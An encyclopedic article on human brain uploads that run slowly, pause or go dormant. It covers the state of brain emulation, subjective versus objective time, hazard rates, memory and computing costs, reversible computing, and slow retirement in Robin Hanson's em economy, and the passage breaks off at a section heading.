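# Slow-running, paused and dormant uploads

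## What it means to run a mind slowly or to pause it

An upload is a person whose mind runs as software copied from their brain. Nobody has made one, but people have discussed the idea for decades, partly because software has properties that a living brain lacks. An operator can copy a program, move it to another machine, run it fast or slowly, or stop it and restart it years later. If a mind could run as a program, a person might experience a century as a few weeks, or skip it altogether.

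An upload is also commonly called an "emulation" or "em". In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) uses "em" for a computing device that closely mimics the patterns of signals in one particular human brain.

### From a brain to a program

In a talk on the book, Hanson compares uploading to moving an old program to a new computer. One way is to study how the program works and rewrite it. Another is to write an emulator, which makes the new computer behave like the old one, and then move the program across without understanding it. Uploading takes the second approach with a brain. Hanson says it would need cheap, fast parallel computers, scans detailed enough to show which cells of which type connect to which, and models of how each type of cell takes in signals, changes its internal state and sends signals out.

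*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers emulate animal brains. They record the activity of neurons while the animal is alive. After its death they fix the brain chemically, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick, and photograph each section, usually with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron through the images and people correct its mistakes, which produces a wiring map, or connectome. Modellers write equations for the cells and fit them to the recordings. In one of the simplest models, a neuron adds up the current it receives, leaks some of it away, fires when the total crosses a threshold, and resets. "Running" the brain means having a computer update all these modelled cells repeatedly, in very small time steps.

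The mapping destroys the brain, so a person scanned in this way would not wake up beside their upload.

A program that merely talks like somebody would not count as an upload. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a simulation, which may match a system's outputs by any means, from an emulation, which matches them by reproducing the same internal causes at some chosen level of detail. Their example is a language model trained on a person's diary. It could imitate the writing style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably make up an answer. An emulation of the writer would either retrieve the memory or report that it was missing.

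### How far brain emulation has got

No one has uploaded a human, and the work on animals is at an early stage. Complete wiring maps exist only for small creatures such as the roundworm *C. elegans*, with about 300 neurons, and the fruit fly, with about 140,000. The largest piece of human brain mapped at the level of single synapses (the contacts between neurons) is about one cubic millimetre of cortex. Zanichelli and colleagues report that people had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells.

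In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected a model of a fly's brain to a simulated body and presented the result as a brain emulation. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* notes that the brain model rests on a 2024 study by Philip Shiu and colleagues. Shiu's team gave every neuron the same threshold and time constants. They set the strength of each connection by multiplying the number of contacts on a map of the brain's wiring by a single constant, which they found by trial and error. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, writes of the fly demonstrations that spread in September 2026 that "we have not uploaded flies", and lists what such a map leaves out, including the actual strength and delay of each synapse and the electrical properties of each cell.

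The experts surveyed in *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) did not expect whole brain emulation soon, and there was some doubt that anyone will ever achieve it. Maximilian Schons, who co-wrote the 2025 brain emulation report, is more hopeful. In *Building Brains on a Computer* (Asimov Press), he says he thinks the first human brain on a computer is likely within the next few decades, though not within the next few years.

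### Objective time, subjective time and speed

Objective time is time as clocks in the outside world measure it. Subjective time is time as the upload lives through it. The speed of an upload, written s, is the ratio of the two:

s = subjective time ÷ objective time

A biological human has s = 1. For an upload, s depends on how fast the computer runs the steps of the simulation. Suppose each step simulates a tenth of a millisecond of brain activity, so 10,000 steps make one second of experience. A computer that completes those steps in one second runs the person at s = 1. If it takes 17 seconds, s is 1/17, and if it takes a thousandth of a second, s is 1,000. Hanson calls an em running at s = 1,000 a kilo-em and one running at s = 1/1,000 a milli-em.

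| Speed (s) | Subjective time in one objective year | Objective time that passes during one subjective day |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 years | about 1 minute 26 seconds |
| 1 | 1 year | 1 day |
| 1/17 | about 21½ days | 17 days |
| 1/1,000 | about 8¾ hours | about 2 years 9 months |
| 0 | none | no day ever passes |

A slow upload would not feel slow, because every process in the model slows by the same factor, including whatever processes the person uses to judge how long something lasts. In a virtual room running at the same speed, the person would notice the slowdown only by looking out at the physical world, which would seem sped up. At s = 1/1,000, the sun would seem to cross the sky in about 43 seconds.

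The largest brain models that researchers have run had speeds far below 1. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a Japanese model of the human cerebellum, with 68 billion neurons, that ran 578 times slower than real time on a supercomputer. At that rate, a year of computing would simulate about 15 hours of brain activity. A later model on the scale of the whole brain, with 86 billion neurons, ran between 65 and 119 times slower than real time. Neither was an upload of a person, since both teams worked from general anatomy or coarse brain imaging and had no cell-by-cell map of anyone's brain.

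### Slow, part-time and stopped

Slow-running means running without a break at below human speed (s < 1). The word is also relative, so an upload at s = 1 is a slow-runner too if most uploads run at 1,000 times human speed, as Hanson expects of the working population in his em economy.

Running slowly is easy to confuse with running part of the time, because the totals can be the same. Suppose that over one objective year, Anna runs continuously at s = 1/17, while Ben runs at s = 1 for 21½ days, spread over the year, and is off for the rest. Each lives through 21½ days. In general, an upload that runs at speed s for a fraction f of the time has an average speed of f × s, and you can't tell from the average which arrangement produced it.

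Their years are quite different, though. If a friend with a biological brain speaks to Anna for five seconds, she hears about 0.3 seconds of sound. If her reply takes her five seconds, the friend waits 85. They can hold a conversation only if somebody records each side and replays it at the other's speed. But Anna is always running, so she can follow events over weeks or months and act on them. On the days when Ben is on, he can talk normally, go to a wedding and sign a contract. Between those days he can do nothing, and he depends on another person or an automatic schedule to switch him back on.

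An upload is paused when its program has stopped and its full state is in storage, so that s = 0 until a restart. A paused upload is called dormant if it stays paused for a long or open-ended time. There is no sharp boundary between the two, and the technical operation is the same whether the computer halts for a second to move the program to another machine or for five hundred years. Even Anna's continuous run consists of separate steps with waits between them, which is the basis for the claim that slow running and pausing do not differ in kind.

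### Why a stopped program loses nothing

If somebody leaves a long division half finished on a sheet of paper, anyone who picks it up a year later will reach the same answer as if there had been no interruption, provided every digit is still legible. The next line depends only on the digits already on the page and the rules of division.

A running program works the same way. At each moment it has a state, which is the complete list of numbers that the computer is holding for it. Call the state after n steps xₙ, and call whatever comes in from outside during that step (sound, light, messages) iₙ. The program is then a fixed rule F that gives the next state:

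xₙ₊₁ = F(xₙ, iₙ)

The date does not appear on the right-hand side unless someone supplies it as input. If an operator stores xₙ exactly and a computer applies F to it a thousand years later with the same input, the result is the same xₙ₊₁ that would have followed at once, so an upload paused mid-sentence would continue that sentence.

Saving an upload's state exactly means saving far more than the wiring. The state includes the voltage of every cell, the present strength of every synapse, the signals travelling between neurons, the levels of the chemicals that the model tracks, and the condition of the virtual body. If the model uses random numbers to imitate noise in the brain, the state also includes the position of the random-number generator. An operator who kept only the wiring and the synapse strengths might preserve a person's long-term memories, but would lose whatever they were thinking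 at the time.

An operator can keep a stored digital file exact by checking it for errors. A short code computed from the file will almost certainly change if even one number in the file does, and the operator can then restore the correct value from a second copy. A brain can't be kept unchanged in a comparable way, because sleep and anaesthesia leave it running and changing, and it decays when its blood supply stops.

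Pausing an emulation has one advantage over running it, which is that a paused emulation does not accumulate error. Asterisk's *We can, must, and will simulate nematode brains* sets a standard for simulating even a worm. The model should respond to a poke or a flash of light as the real animal would, and should keep doing so without errors building up over time. An imperfect upload might fail this standard by gradually drifting away from the person it copied. The error builds up with the steps the computer performs, so it grows with subjective time, which does not pass during a pause.

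An operator could also save copies of an upload while it is running. Hanson estimates that ems could afford to save an archive copy at least every five subjective minutes. After a hardware failure, the operator would restart the person from the last copy, and they would lose at most the few minutes since it was saved.

### The hazard rate

A paused upload can be restarted only if its file still exists. Hanson points out that computer files, like houses and cars, can in principle last forever, but only if somebody keeps maintaining them. An upload's file could be lost if machines fail, the company storing it goes bankrupt, a war destroys the building, or the people in charge decide to erase it.

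The hazard rate, written h, puts a number on this. It is the chance per unit of objective time that a stored or running mind is permanently lost. Take the simplest case, in which h stays constant. Divide a long period T into n short intervals. The chance of loss in each is about hT/n, so the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − hT/n)ⁿ, and as the intervals become shorter this approaches

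e^(−hT)

where e is about 2.718. The mean survival time is 1/h.

If h is one in a thousand per year, the mean survival time is 1,000 years. An upload who pauses for a century has a 90 percent chance of surviving the pause, because e^(−0.1) is about 0.90. The chance falls to 37 percent for a pause of 1,000 years and to 5 percent for 3,000 years. The median survival time is about 693 years, well below the mean, because a few very long survivals raise the average.

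Treating h as constant is a simplification, because real dangers come in bursts, and a century of peace may have a much lower hazard than a decade of war. When h varies, the hazard accumulated over the whole period replaces hT in the formula. Extra copies help mainly against dangers that affect each copy independently. If each of two copies has an independent 10 percent chance of loss over a century, the chance of losing both is 1 percent. But a law ordering the deletion of all dormant uploads, or the collapse of the society that maintains the computers, would destroy both.

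The hazard h applies per objective year, so an upload that runs more slowly can expect less subjective life. At a constant speed s, its expected subjective lifetime is s/h. With h again at one in a thousand per year, an upload can expect 1,000 years of experience at s = 1, about 59 years at s = 1/17, and one year at s = 1/1,000. Hanson similarly writes that the instability of em civilization limits how long a slow retiree can expect to live.

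### What slowing and pausing might be for

Hanson expects the hardware cost of running an em to be roughly proportional to its speed over a wide range, so a retired upload might live for a very long time on modest savings by running slowly. Someone who wants to see a distant date, or who hopes for a remedy that does not exist yet, could pause until then. An upload who normally ran much faster could also slow down to s = 1 to keep pace with biological people, such as a parent, a spouse or the members of a court.

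It is still disputed whether the person who wakes after a pause is the one who went into it or a new person with the same memories. If it is the same person, there is also disagreement about whether a long dormancy is bad for them. They would feel nothing during it, but they might wake to find that everyone they knew had died.

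## What a slow mind costs and where the saving stops

An upload needs processors to work out each step of the simulation and memory to hold the mind's state between steps. Let C be the cost of the processors when the upload runs at human speed, and M the cost of the memory, both per hour of objective time. At speed s:

cost per objective hour = M + C × s

If an upload runs at half speed, its operator needs the processors for only half of each hour and can rent them out for the other half. Nobody else can use the memory, though, because the next step starts from the mind's full state and the computer has to keep all of it, however long the wait. Hanson makes the same point in *Fast Em Bosses*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, where he expects very slow ems (uploads) to pay a premium because they still have to store a mental state.

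Suppose M is $1 and C is $100.

| Speed (s) | Cost per objective hour | Cost per subjective hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $101 | $101 |
| 1/10 | $11 | $110 |
| 1/100 | $2 | $200 |
| 1/200 | $1.50 | $300 |
| 1/1,000 | $1.10 | $1,100 |
| 0 | $1 | no subjective time passes |

The base speed is the speed at which computing costs as much as memory. Computing costs C × s and memory costs M, so the base speed is M/C, which is 1/100 here. Far above the base speed, halving the speed almost halves the bill. At the base speed the bill is 2M, and halving the speed cuts it by only a quarter, to 1.5M. The next halving saves a sixth, and the bill never falls below M however much the mind is slowed.

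The cost per subjective hour is C + M/s, which rises as s falls, so in this model slowing down never makes an hour of experience cheaper. It only lowers what the upload spends per objective hour, which helps an upload whose income arrives in objective time, such as a retiree living on interest.

### The 2015 estimates

Hanson wanted to know how slow the slowest ems would run, and asked Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, for figures on the brain. Grace (2015) explains in *Time flies when robots rule the earth* that the prices of computing and memory had fallen at roughly similar rates. If that continued, their ratio in 2015 would be a reasonable, if noisy, guide to their ratio decades later. From her numbers, Hanson estimated a base speed between 10⁻¹⁴ and 10⁻⁶ of human speed, with a middle estimate of 10⁻¹⁰. In *The Ghosts Of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, he adds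 that the price ratio had apparently changed little over four decades.

The memory figure was 10 to 100 terabytes, which AI Impacts (2015) took to be the common view among computational neuroscientists. It comes from multiplying 100 billion neurons by about 1,000 connections each and allowing roughly one byte per connection. AI Impacts' *Costs of human-level hardware* prices disk space at $30 a terabyte, so this much storage costs between $0.007 and $0.07 an hour if the disks last five years. For computing, it uses a range of 10^13.5 to 10^25 FLOPS (arithmetic operations per second), which costs from $2 an hour to $700 billion an hour.

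Dividing the lowest storage cost by the highest computing cost gives the published lower bound of 10⁻¹⁴. But dividing the highest storage cost by the lowest computing cost gives about 1/29, not the published upper bound of 10⁻⁶. AI Impacts also priced computing by how fast a machine passes signals between its parts, and on that basis its *Cost of human-level information storage* puts the ratio between 1/20,000,000 and 1/70,000. The middle estimate of 10⁻¹⁰ deserves little weight because it is only the midpoint of the published range on a logarithmic scale.

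Pairing the smallest memory with the largest amount of computing is also odd, because a simulation detailed enough to need 10²⁵ operations a second would surely have more than 10 terabytes to keep track of. Zanichelli and colleagues quote their ranges from a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, in which computing rises from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ FLOPS and memory from 5 × 10¹⁵ to 1.12 × 10²⁸ bits. If the low ends belong together and so do the high ends, the base speed at 2015 prices is between about 1/160 and 1/70,000.

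Grace illustrated the estimate with a person who had been running at these speeds since the beginning of the universe. She said they would have lived through about an hour at the slowest speed, a year at the middle one and a thousand years at the fastest. The universe is about 13.8 billion years old, so the first two figures are right (1.2 hours and 1.4 years), but at 10⁻⁶ the answer is about 14,000 years. She also said that a slow em would jump almost immediately to whatever comes after the em economy. That depends heavily on which speed is correct, because a thousand objective years would last three seconds for the em at 10⁻¹⁰ and nearly nine hours at 10⁻⁶.

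### The ratio at 2026 prices

Estimates of the memory have since grown. Scientific American's *New Estimate Boosts the Human Brain's Memory Capacity 10-Fold* reports that researchers at the Salk Institute put the brain's capacity at around a petabyte, or 1,000 terabytes. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 LessWrong post, assumes 100 bits for each of 170 trillion synapses, or about 2 petabytes for the wiring map alone. A running mind that can learn needs more, and the post's appendices put its state at 3.5 to 5 petabytes. These figures are rough, since the writer says the AI model Claude wrote most of the appendices.

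The same appendices estimate that the program needs 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOPS if it updates every synapse at every step, and about 6 × 10¹⁷ if it updates a synapse only when a signal arrives. At $2 an hour for an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, the two versions cost about $900,000 and $10,000 an hour. Cloud storage at $20 per terabyte per month adds $137 an hour for the larger mind and $96 for the smaller.

| Basis | Memory, per hour | Computing at s = 1, per hour | Base speed |
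|---|---|---|---|
| 2015, Hanson's published range | $0.007–0.07 | $2–700 billion | 10⁻¹⁴ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 2015, pricing signal traffic | $0.007–0.07 | $4,700–170,000 | 1/20 million to 1/70,000 |
| 2026, every synapse at every step | $137 | $900,000 | about 1/6,600 |
| 2026, synapses updated on arrival of a signal | $96 | $10,000 | about 1/100 |
| 2026, as above, state kept on the chips | $80,000 | $10,000 | about 8 |

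With the state in cloud storage, the 2026 base speed is more than a million times Hanson's middle estimate. Price changes explain little of that difference. The state is now about a hundred times larger, and cloud prices also cover buildings, staff and spare capacity, whereas AI Impacts counted only the disks.

Still, the prices of storage and computing have not fallen together. AI Impacts noted in 2015 that the price of storage had hardly fallen since 2011, after decades of falling tenfold every 4.6 years. The LessWrong post's estimate for buying storage works out at $10 to $50 a terabyte, the same as in 2015. Computing has become cheaper. Renting an H100 costs less than half as much per operation as AI Impacts calculated for owning hardware in 2015, even though the rent includes electricity and the owner's profit.

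Memory prices rose sharply in 2026. The market research firm TrendForce (2026) forecast in February that contract prices for DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, would rise by 90–95 percent in one quarter, and those for NAND flash, used in solid-state drives, by 55–60 percent. The firm's *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26* (2026) forecast further rises of 58–63 percent for DRAM and 70–75 percent for NAND in the next quarter. If both forecasts held, the price of DRAM roughly tripled in half a year. A shortage can pass, but more expensive memory and cheaper computing both raise the base speed.

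A reader of Hanson's post objected that the ratio of processing to memory in real machines was not constant. Hanson replied in the comments on Overcoming Bias that the reader's graph counted RAM instead of disk and looked fairly steady for sixty years. He added that a changing ratio would make the future base speed harder to estimate but would not undermine the idea.

The distinction between RAM and disk matters more than his reply suggests, because a processor can't work on a mind stored on disk. The LessWrong post assumes that the whole state must stay in the fast memory attached to the chips. At 80 gigabytes per chip, 3.5 petabytes takes about 40,000 H100s, although 5,000 could do the arithmetic. The operator rents the other 35,000 only for their memory. Slowing this upload from s = 1 to s = 1/17 would save nothing, because the bill would stay at $80,000 an hour while more of the processors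 sat idle. Zanichelli and colleagues also conclude that memory and the links between chips, not processing power, now limit simulations of mammal brains.

Much cheaper computing would have a similar effect. Joseph Carlsmith, in a report published by Coefficient Giving, finds it plausible that 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOPS would match the human brain's performance at tasks. Matching task performance is a lower bar than reproducing a particular person. But if 10¹⁵ FLOPS and one petabyte were enough for an upload, computing would cost about $30 an hour and cloud storage about $27 an hour, and the base speed would be close to human speed.

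### What the formula leaves out

The formula has a single price for memory, but in practice a paused upload can move to cheaper storage. This can make Ben much cheaper to run than Anna, although each lives 21½ days in a year. Ben needs the 40,000 chips only on the days when he is on and costs $96 an hour the rest of the time, so his average bill is about $4,800 an hour. If Anna's state stays on the chips all year, her bill is $80,000 an hour.

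Her operator could cut the bill by running her in bursts, loading her state, computing a stretch of experience at s = 1, saving the result and giving the chips to somebody else. The cost of swapping limits how short the bursts can be. If each chip can exchange 10 gigabytes a second with outside storage, it takes 8 seconds to load 80 gigabytes and another 8 to save them. The fleet costs about $360 over those 16 seconds, which is more than running her for ten seconds, so very short bursts make no sense. If she runs for an hour and then stops for sixteen, swapping adds less than half a percent to the bill. Faster links would allow shorter bursts, but even at the speed of the chips' own memory, 3 terabytes a second, each transfer would take 27 milliseconds. Moving petabytes also uses energy, and this schedule makes Anna's life much more like Ben's.

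Stored minds also need upkeep, because somebody has to check and repair the files and replace old disks. An operator who keeps three copies to reduce the hazard rate, h, pays roughly three times as much for storage, which triples the base speed. Choosing the cheapest storage may save money but raise h.

An upload would also need a body and surroundings. Zanichelli and colleagues report the argument that a brain cut off from its senses may not keep working normally for long, and that learned skills depend on the particular body that learned them. They also report the opposing view that a simpler body would do if the brain could adapt. Either way, a virtual house needs less processing as its occupant slows, but the same amount of memory. Uploads who run at the same speed can share a house and split the cost of both, while an upload at an unusual speed might have to pay for one alone.

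### Energy and reversible computing

Slowness can save energy as well as processor time, but only on certain kinds of hardware.

Under Landauer's principle, a computer that erases one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature that is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The minimum is proportional to T, which is why some writers would wait for a colder universe. It does not depend on speed, so a computer that erases the same number of bits per subjective second has the same minimum heat per subjective year at any speed.

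Present machines use far more power than this limit. If the smaller 2026 mind erased 32 bits in each of its 6 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, the Landauer minimum would be about 0.06 watts. Five thousand H100s rated at 700 watts each draw 3.5 megawatts.

A computer can avoid erasing bits if it can undo each of its steps. Charles Bennett showed in the 1970s that such a machine can compute a result, copy it, and then run the computation backwards, which returns its working memory to its blank starting state without erasing anything. Reversible steps still waste some energy when they happen quickly. Thumann and Soloveichik (2026), in *Energy-optimal scheduling for clocked reversible computing*, use a standard approximation in which each step wastes β/τ, where τ is the duration of the step and β depends on the device. A step that takes twice as long therefore wastes half as much. Erasing a saved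 state of b bits dissipates b × kT ln 2 plus a similar term that shrinks as τ grows. Slowing down can thus reduce the waste from a reversible step towards zero, but can't reduce the energy dissipated by erasure below b × kT ln 2.

Running backwards takes memory, because the machine has to keep earlier states to return to. Thumann and Soloveichik work out the schedule that uses the least energy on a computer with room for S saved states. For a long computation, the schedule repeats a block of reversible work and then erases one state. The best block gets longer as the clock slows, up to 2^(S−2) stages. At the slowest speeds, the energy per stage approaches the Landauer minimum for erasing one state divided by 2^(S−2), so room for one more saved state halves it.

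For a mind, room for ten complete states would allow blocks of 256 stages. At 3.5 petabytes each, those states would take 35 petabytes, which multiplies the one cost that slowing can't reduce. Thumann and Soloveichik treat the whole state as one unit and say they ignore parts of a computation that could advance separately, so a real design might need less memory. They also leave out the cost of storing bits. Without that cost or a deadline, they find that the slowest possible clock uses the least energy, but this no longer follows once somebody has to pay for the memory.

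### When slow running pays for itself

Suppose an upload has reversible processors to itself. Let H be their hourly cost as hardware, which the upload pays whether they work fast or slowly, and let E be the hourly energy bill at human speed. If the waste per step falls in proportion to speed and erasure costs are negligible, then

cost per subjective hour = (M + H)/s + E × s

As the upload slows, the hardware term grows and the energy term shrinks. The total is lowest at s = √((M + H)/E), so slowing below human speed makes a subjective year cheaper only if E, the energy bill at human speed, is greater than M + H, the bill for all the hardware. In a talk on revcomp.info, the engineer Michael Frank similarly argues that reversible computing improves cost-efficiency when energy or cooling dominates the cost.

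That is far from true now. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, the 3.5 megawatts cost $350 an hour, under 4 percent of the chips' rent. If today's chips followed the formula, the cheapest speed for an upload would be about five times human speed.

If energy became the dominant cost, so that E is 100 when M + H is 1, a subjective hour would cost 101 at human speed and only 20 at s = 1/10. At s = 1/100 it would cost 101 again, because the upload has to rent hardware for a hundred hours to get one hour of experience. At still lower speeds, a subjective hour would cost more than at human speed.

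Even in that case, spreading the mind over more chips is a better option than slowing it. Quanta Magazine (2025) describes a plan for AI computing in which many reversible chips run slowly in parallel, so the job finishes on time but uses less energy. An upload could do the same at s = 1. If M and H are each 0.5 in the example above, using 14 times as many chips, each at a fourteenth of the speed, costs about 14.6 per subjective hour, compared with 20 for slowing the mind to a tenth. The upload saves by renting its memory for one hour instead of ten. Under these assumptions, whenever slowing the mind would save money, adding chips would save at least as much.

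The assumption that the work divides so easily among chips is the one most likely to fail. In the LessWrong post's design, all the chips must exchange signals after every tenth of a millisecond of simulated time, and a round trip over the network takes about a microsecond. Adding chips means more traffic within the same deadline. Running the mind at s = 1/17 extends the deadline to 1.7 milliseconds, which may be the better reason to slow it on this type of hardware.

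Real circuits also leak. Frank and Shukla (2021), in *Quantum Foundations of Classical Reversible Computing*, add the energy lost to switching, which falls as each step gets longer, to the energy lost to leakage, which rises. The total is lowest at a particular speed, and running more slowly than that wastes energy. To make the circuit N times more efficient at its best speed, engineers would have to improve the ratio of its leakage time to its switching time by N², and each step at the new best speed would take N times as long. *Design of Reversible Computing Systems; Large Logic, Languages, and Circuits* (2023) reports simulated reversible circuits that used about a tenth of the usual energy at around 10 megahertz, and warns against the common belief that such circuits use no energy.

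If an upload wants to live more slowly than it would with its chips running at their most efficient speed, the operator would do better to run the chips at that speed in bursts, save the upload's state after each burst to storage that keeps its contents without power, and switch the chips off until the next one.

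## Slow retirement in Robin Hanson's emulation economy

The retired workers in Hanson's *The Age of Em* (revised 2018) are the most fully described example of uploads who would slow down to live on interest. Hanson applies standard economics, physics and psychology to a world where companies can emulate brains cheaply. He calls this scenario a guess at what would happen if people did little to prevent it, and he doesn't recommend it. Slate Star Codex Abridged's *Book Review* quotes his estimate that the analysis would be useful in at least 30 percent of futures if his main assumptions hold, and in at least 10 percent of all futures.

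### A working life of five weeks

Once a company has an em that can do a job, it can copy the em as fast as factories can build computers. Hanson argues that companies would keep making copies until wages fell close to the cost of running an em. He expects nearly all wages to end up within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities.

An economy that can build workers as quickly as machines could grow very fast. Hanson estimates that it would double in a week to a month, and he uses a month as his working figure. The economist Bryan Caplan quotes Hanson's two reasons in a critical review on Econlib. The first is that a 3D printer can already make about half of its own parts in three days. If the other half took ten times as long, the printer could copy itself in five weeks. The second is the history of growth. By Hanson's figures, the economy doubled about every 250,000 years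 when people foraged, every 1,000 years when they farmed, and every 15 years under industry. Another jump of similar size would bring the doubling time to between three weeks and three months.

In his talks, Hanson derives the typical working speed from two pressures. The faster an em runs, the more it notices signal delays, so the closer it has to be to its colleagues. At s = 16 they need to be within about 1,000 kilometres, and at s = 1,000 within about 15. But if an em runs slowly, its trade changes before its career is over. Hanson's compromise is s = 1,000. At that speed, the month in which the economy doubles lasts 83 subjective years. On The Jim Rutt Show, a podcast, he rounded this to a century, and said that after about that long an em's mind would be too fragile to compete with younger ones.

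Hanson bases the claim about fragility on an analogy with software. Programmers find that software repeatedly adapted to particular circumstances becomes hard to adapt further. People also know more as they age but learn new things less easily. Hanson infers that an emulated brain would likewise become less adaptable with experience. Nobody has seen a human mind work for a hundred years without an ageing body, so the length of an emulation's career is a guess. The book's *Introduction* puts the age of peak productivity anywhere between 50 subjective years and a few centuries.

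At s = 1,000, a century of experience takes 36½ days, so an em could begin a career and become too old for it in about five weeks. *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Reason's review of the book, describes three things that might happen next. Somebody could erase the em, with or without its consent. It could go into an archive and wake now and then to see what had changed, which is roughly how Ben lives. Or, if it had savings, it could live on the returns at a speed it could afford.

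Hanson thinks ems would take erasure calmly, because erasing a copy made a few hours ago loses only those few hours. A reviewer in Reason magazine doubts this, since every copy would be a fully aware person. Hanson's argument is also weaker for an em at the end of a long career, who has a century of memories that no younger copy shares.

### Living on the interest

Take an em called Clara, who has just finished her century of work. Suppose that running her costs W a month at s = 1,000, and therefore W/1,000 a month at human speed. If her investments grow as fast as the economy, they double every month, which means that they earn ln 2, or about 0.69, of their value per month. The capital K that pays for human speed indefinitely is therefore given by

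0.69 × K = W/1,000

and K is about W/690. That is the cost of running Clara at her working speed for roughly one objective hour, or six weeks of her own time.

This is very little to save over a hundred years. In a review of Hanson's book, the blog Bayesian Investor asks whether "near subsistence" means wages 50 percent or 1 percent above the cost of living, and interprets Hanson as hinting at the larger figure. Either would be enough to retire on. If Clara saved 1 percent of her running cost throughout her career, she would end up with a year's running cost even without interest, which would pay for a retirement at about eight times human speed. Saving 50 percent would pay for more than 400 times human speed. Hanson's example in his talks, retirement at 1 percent of working speed, requires a little over a year's running cost.

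Hanson expects the whole em era to last an objective year or two before something else replaces it. If Clara retires at s = 1, she would live for only a year or two of her own time before then, after a career of a hundred years. To live another ten years within one objective year, she would have to run at s = 10 and have ten times the capital.

Hanson doesn't forecast what comes after the em era. In *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), published by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, he says that something else may follow, "I know not what", and that em retirees will care greatly about what it is. *Reason* magazine suggests a world run by artificial superintelligence. Everything Clara hopes to experience beyond her first year or two of retirement would happen in that world.

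### When a slower life is a longer one

Clara could instead run fast until she had spent her savings. Let C again be the cost of running her processors for an hour at human speed, and ignore the cost of storing her mind. Her capital K then buys K/C hours of experience. Her speed doesn't affect this total, provided she is quick enough for interest and accidents to make no difference.

If she lives on the return instead, and the return is r per objective hour, she can spend rK an hour. That pays for a speed of

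s = rK/C

With a constant hazard rate h, her expected subjective lifetime of s/h comes to

rK/(Ch)

Dividing this by K/C leaves r/h, so living slowly on the return gives her a longer expected life only if the return r exceeds the hazard h.

Clara should live on the return if she is more likely than not to survive until her money doubles, which takes one month in Hanson's economy. This is the same condition, because her chance of surviving that long is above one half if and only if r is greater than h.

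Suppose that Clara survives a year and a half on average, because the era ends at about that point and she ends with it. The return is 8.3 a year and the hazard is 0.67 a year, so r/h is about 12. She can expect a year and a half of life at human speed, compared with six weeks if she spends her savings at once. But she has about an 8 percent chance of being lost in the first six weeks of her retirement, in which case she will have had less life than the quick spender.

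The result ignores the cost of storage. If storage costs M an hour, only rK − M is left for computing. This hardly matters to Clara, but someone with a much smaller fortune might not be able to afford storage at all. The result also assumes that the return, the hazard and the price of computing stay constant, and that an hour of experience is worth the same to Clara whenever it comes. Finally, it treats losing her money as losing her life, which is reasonable if nobody else would pay to keep her.

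The calculation compares only two ways of spending, and the same assumptions allow a more general rule. Suppose Clara spends a fixed fraction q of her remaining capital per hour. Her capital after time t is then K × e^((r − q)t), and her chance of still being there is e^(−ht). Multiplying her speed at each moment by that chance, and adding up over all time, gives an expected life of

(K/C) × q/(q + h − r)

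as long as q is greater than r − h. If q is very large, this comes to K/C, the result for spending everything at once. If q = r, it comes to rK/(Ch). When r is greater than h, the expected life keeps rising as q falls, and it has no upper limit as q approaches r − h. On this reckoning Clara should always save more and live later.

That advice applies the formula beyond its assumptions. The averages are enormous because of the small chance that she survives for a very long time and then has an immense fortune to spend. They depend on the economy doubling every month forever, which Hanson writes in the *Introduction* can't happen.

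### Ghosts

Clara would be a minor figure in the society around her. On Overcoming Bias, Hanson compares slow retirees to the ghosts of folklore, which linger in their old haunts, brood on old matters and have little effect on the physical world. Slow ems would have less wealth, status and awareness than working ems, and would be set in their ways. They would answer slowly and find it hard to act together. They might spend much of their time watching and judging the workers, who would see them only if they chose a special view of the virtual world. Hanson thinks workers would usually be wise to ignore them.

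If Clara runs at human speed and takes five seconds to answer a question, a colleague still running at s = 1,000 experiences an 83-minute wait. In his talk, Hanson says that fast emulations live in a world that seems made of granite, where almost nothing changes. He says that slow emulations see everything around them move like a swarm of insects and have to find somewhere safe to keep their fingers.

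Clara's share of the world's wealth would also shrink, even with her income secure. If she spends the whole return each month, her capital stays the same while the economy doubles, so her share would fall by a factor of about 4,000 in a year.

Hanson's comparison with ghosts fits Clara's relations with those who run faster, but we learn little from it about what her life is like from the inside. She wouldn't feel slow, and with other retirees at her own speed she could talk, quarrel and go for walks as normally as anyone.

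A retiree whose investments did badly could slow down further. Hanson expects ems to gather at particular speeds, each about eight times the next, because people who want to meet need to run at the same rate. Ten such steps lead from s = 1,000 down to about a millionth of human speed. In his account, unlucky retirees could slow down many times before being erased. Slowing saves little below the base speed, however, and the 2026 cost estimates put that speed much higher than he supposed.

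Gradually slowing down cuts an upload's subjective life in the same proportion as it cuts the running cost, though it looks gentler than dying. If Clara slows from human speed (s = 1) to s = 1/1,000 with one year of the era left, she will experience less than nine hours before it ends. At a millionth of human speed, she will experience about half a minute.

Most ems wouldn't get even that far. Hanson expects the majority at any one time to be "spurs", copies that do a task lasting a few hours and then end or retire to a far lower speed. In a review of Hanson's book on the site Hardcover, a reader asks whether a charity could afford to collect spurs and run them at a millionth of human speed or less. An endowment equal to the cost of running a spur for about four seconds would pay for the computing, although the spur would live for only about a minute in two objective years.

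Storage is the larger expense. If storing a mind costs as much as running it at 1/6,600 of human speed, as on one of the 2026 estimates, storing a spur indefinitely would cost the charity about as much as running it for ten minutes. If storage costs as much as running the mind at 1/100 of human speed, the figure rises to more than ten hours. Hanson expects many spur tasks to take about an hour, so storing a spur could cost more than running it did.

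### Whether retirees keep their property

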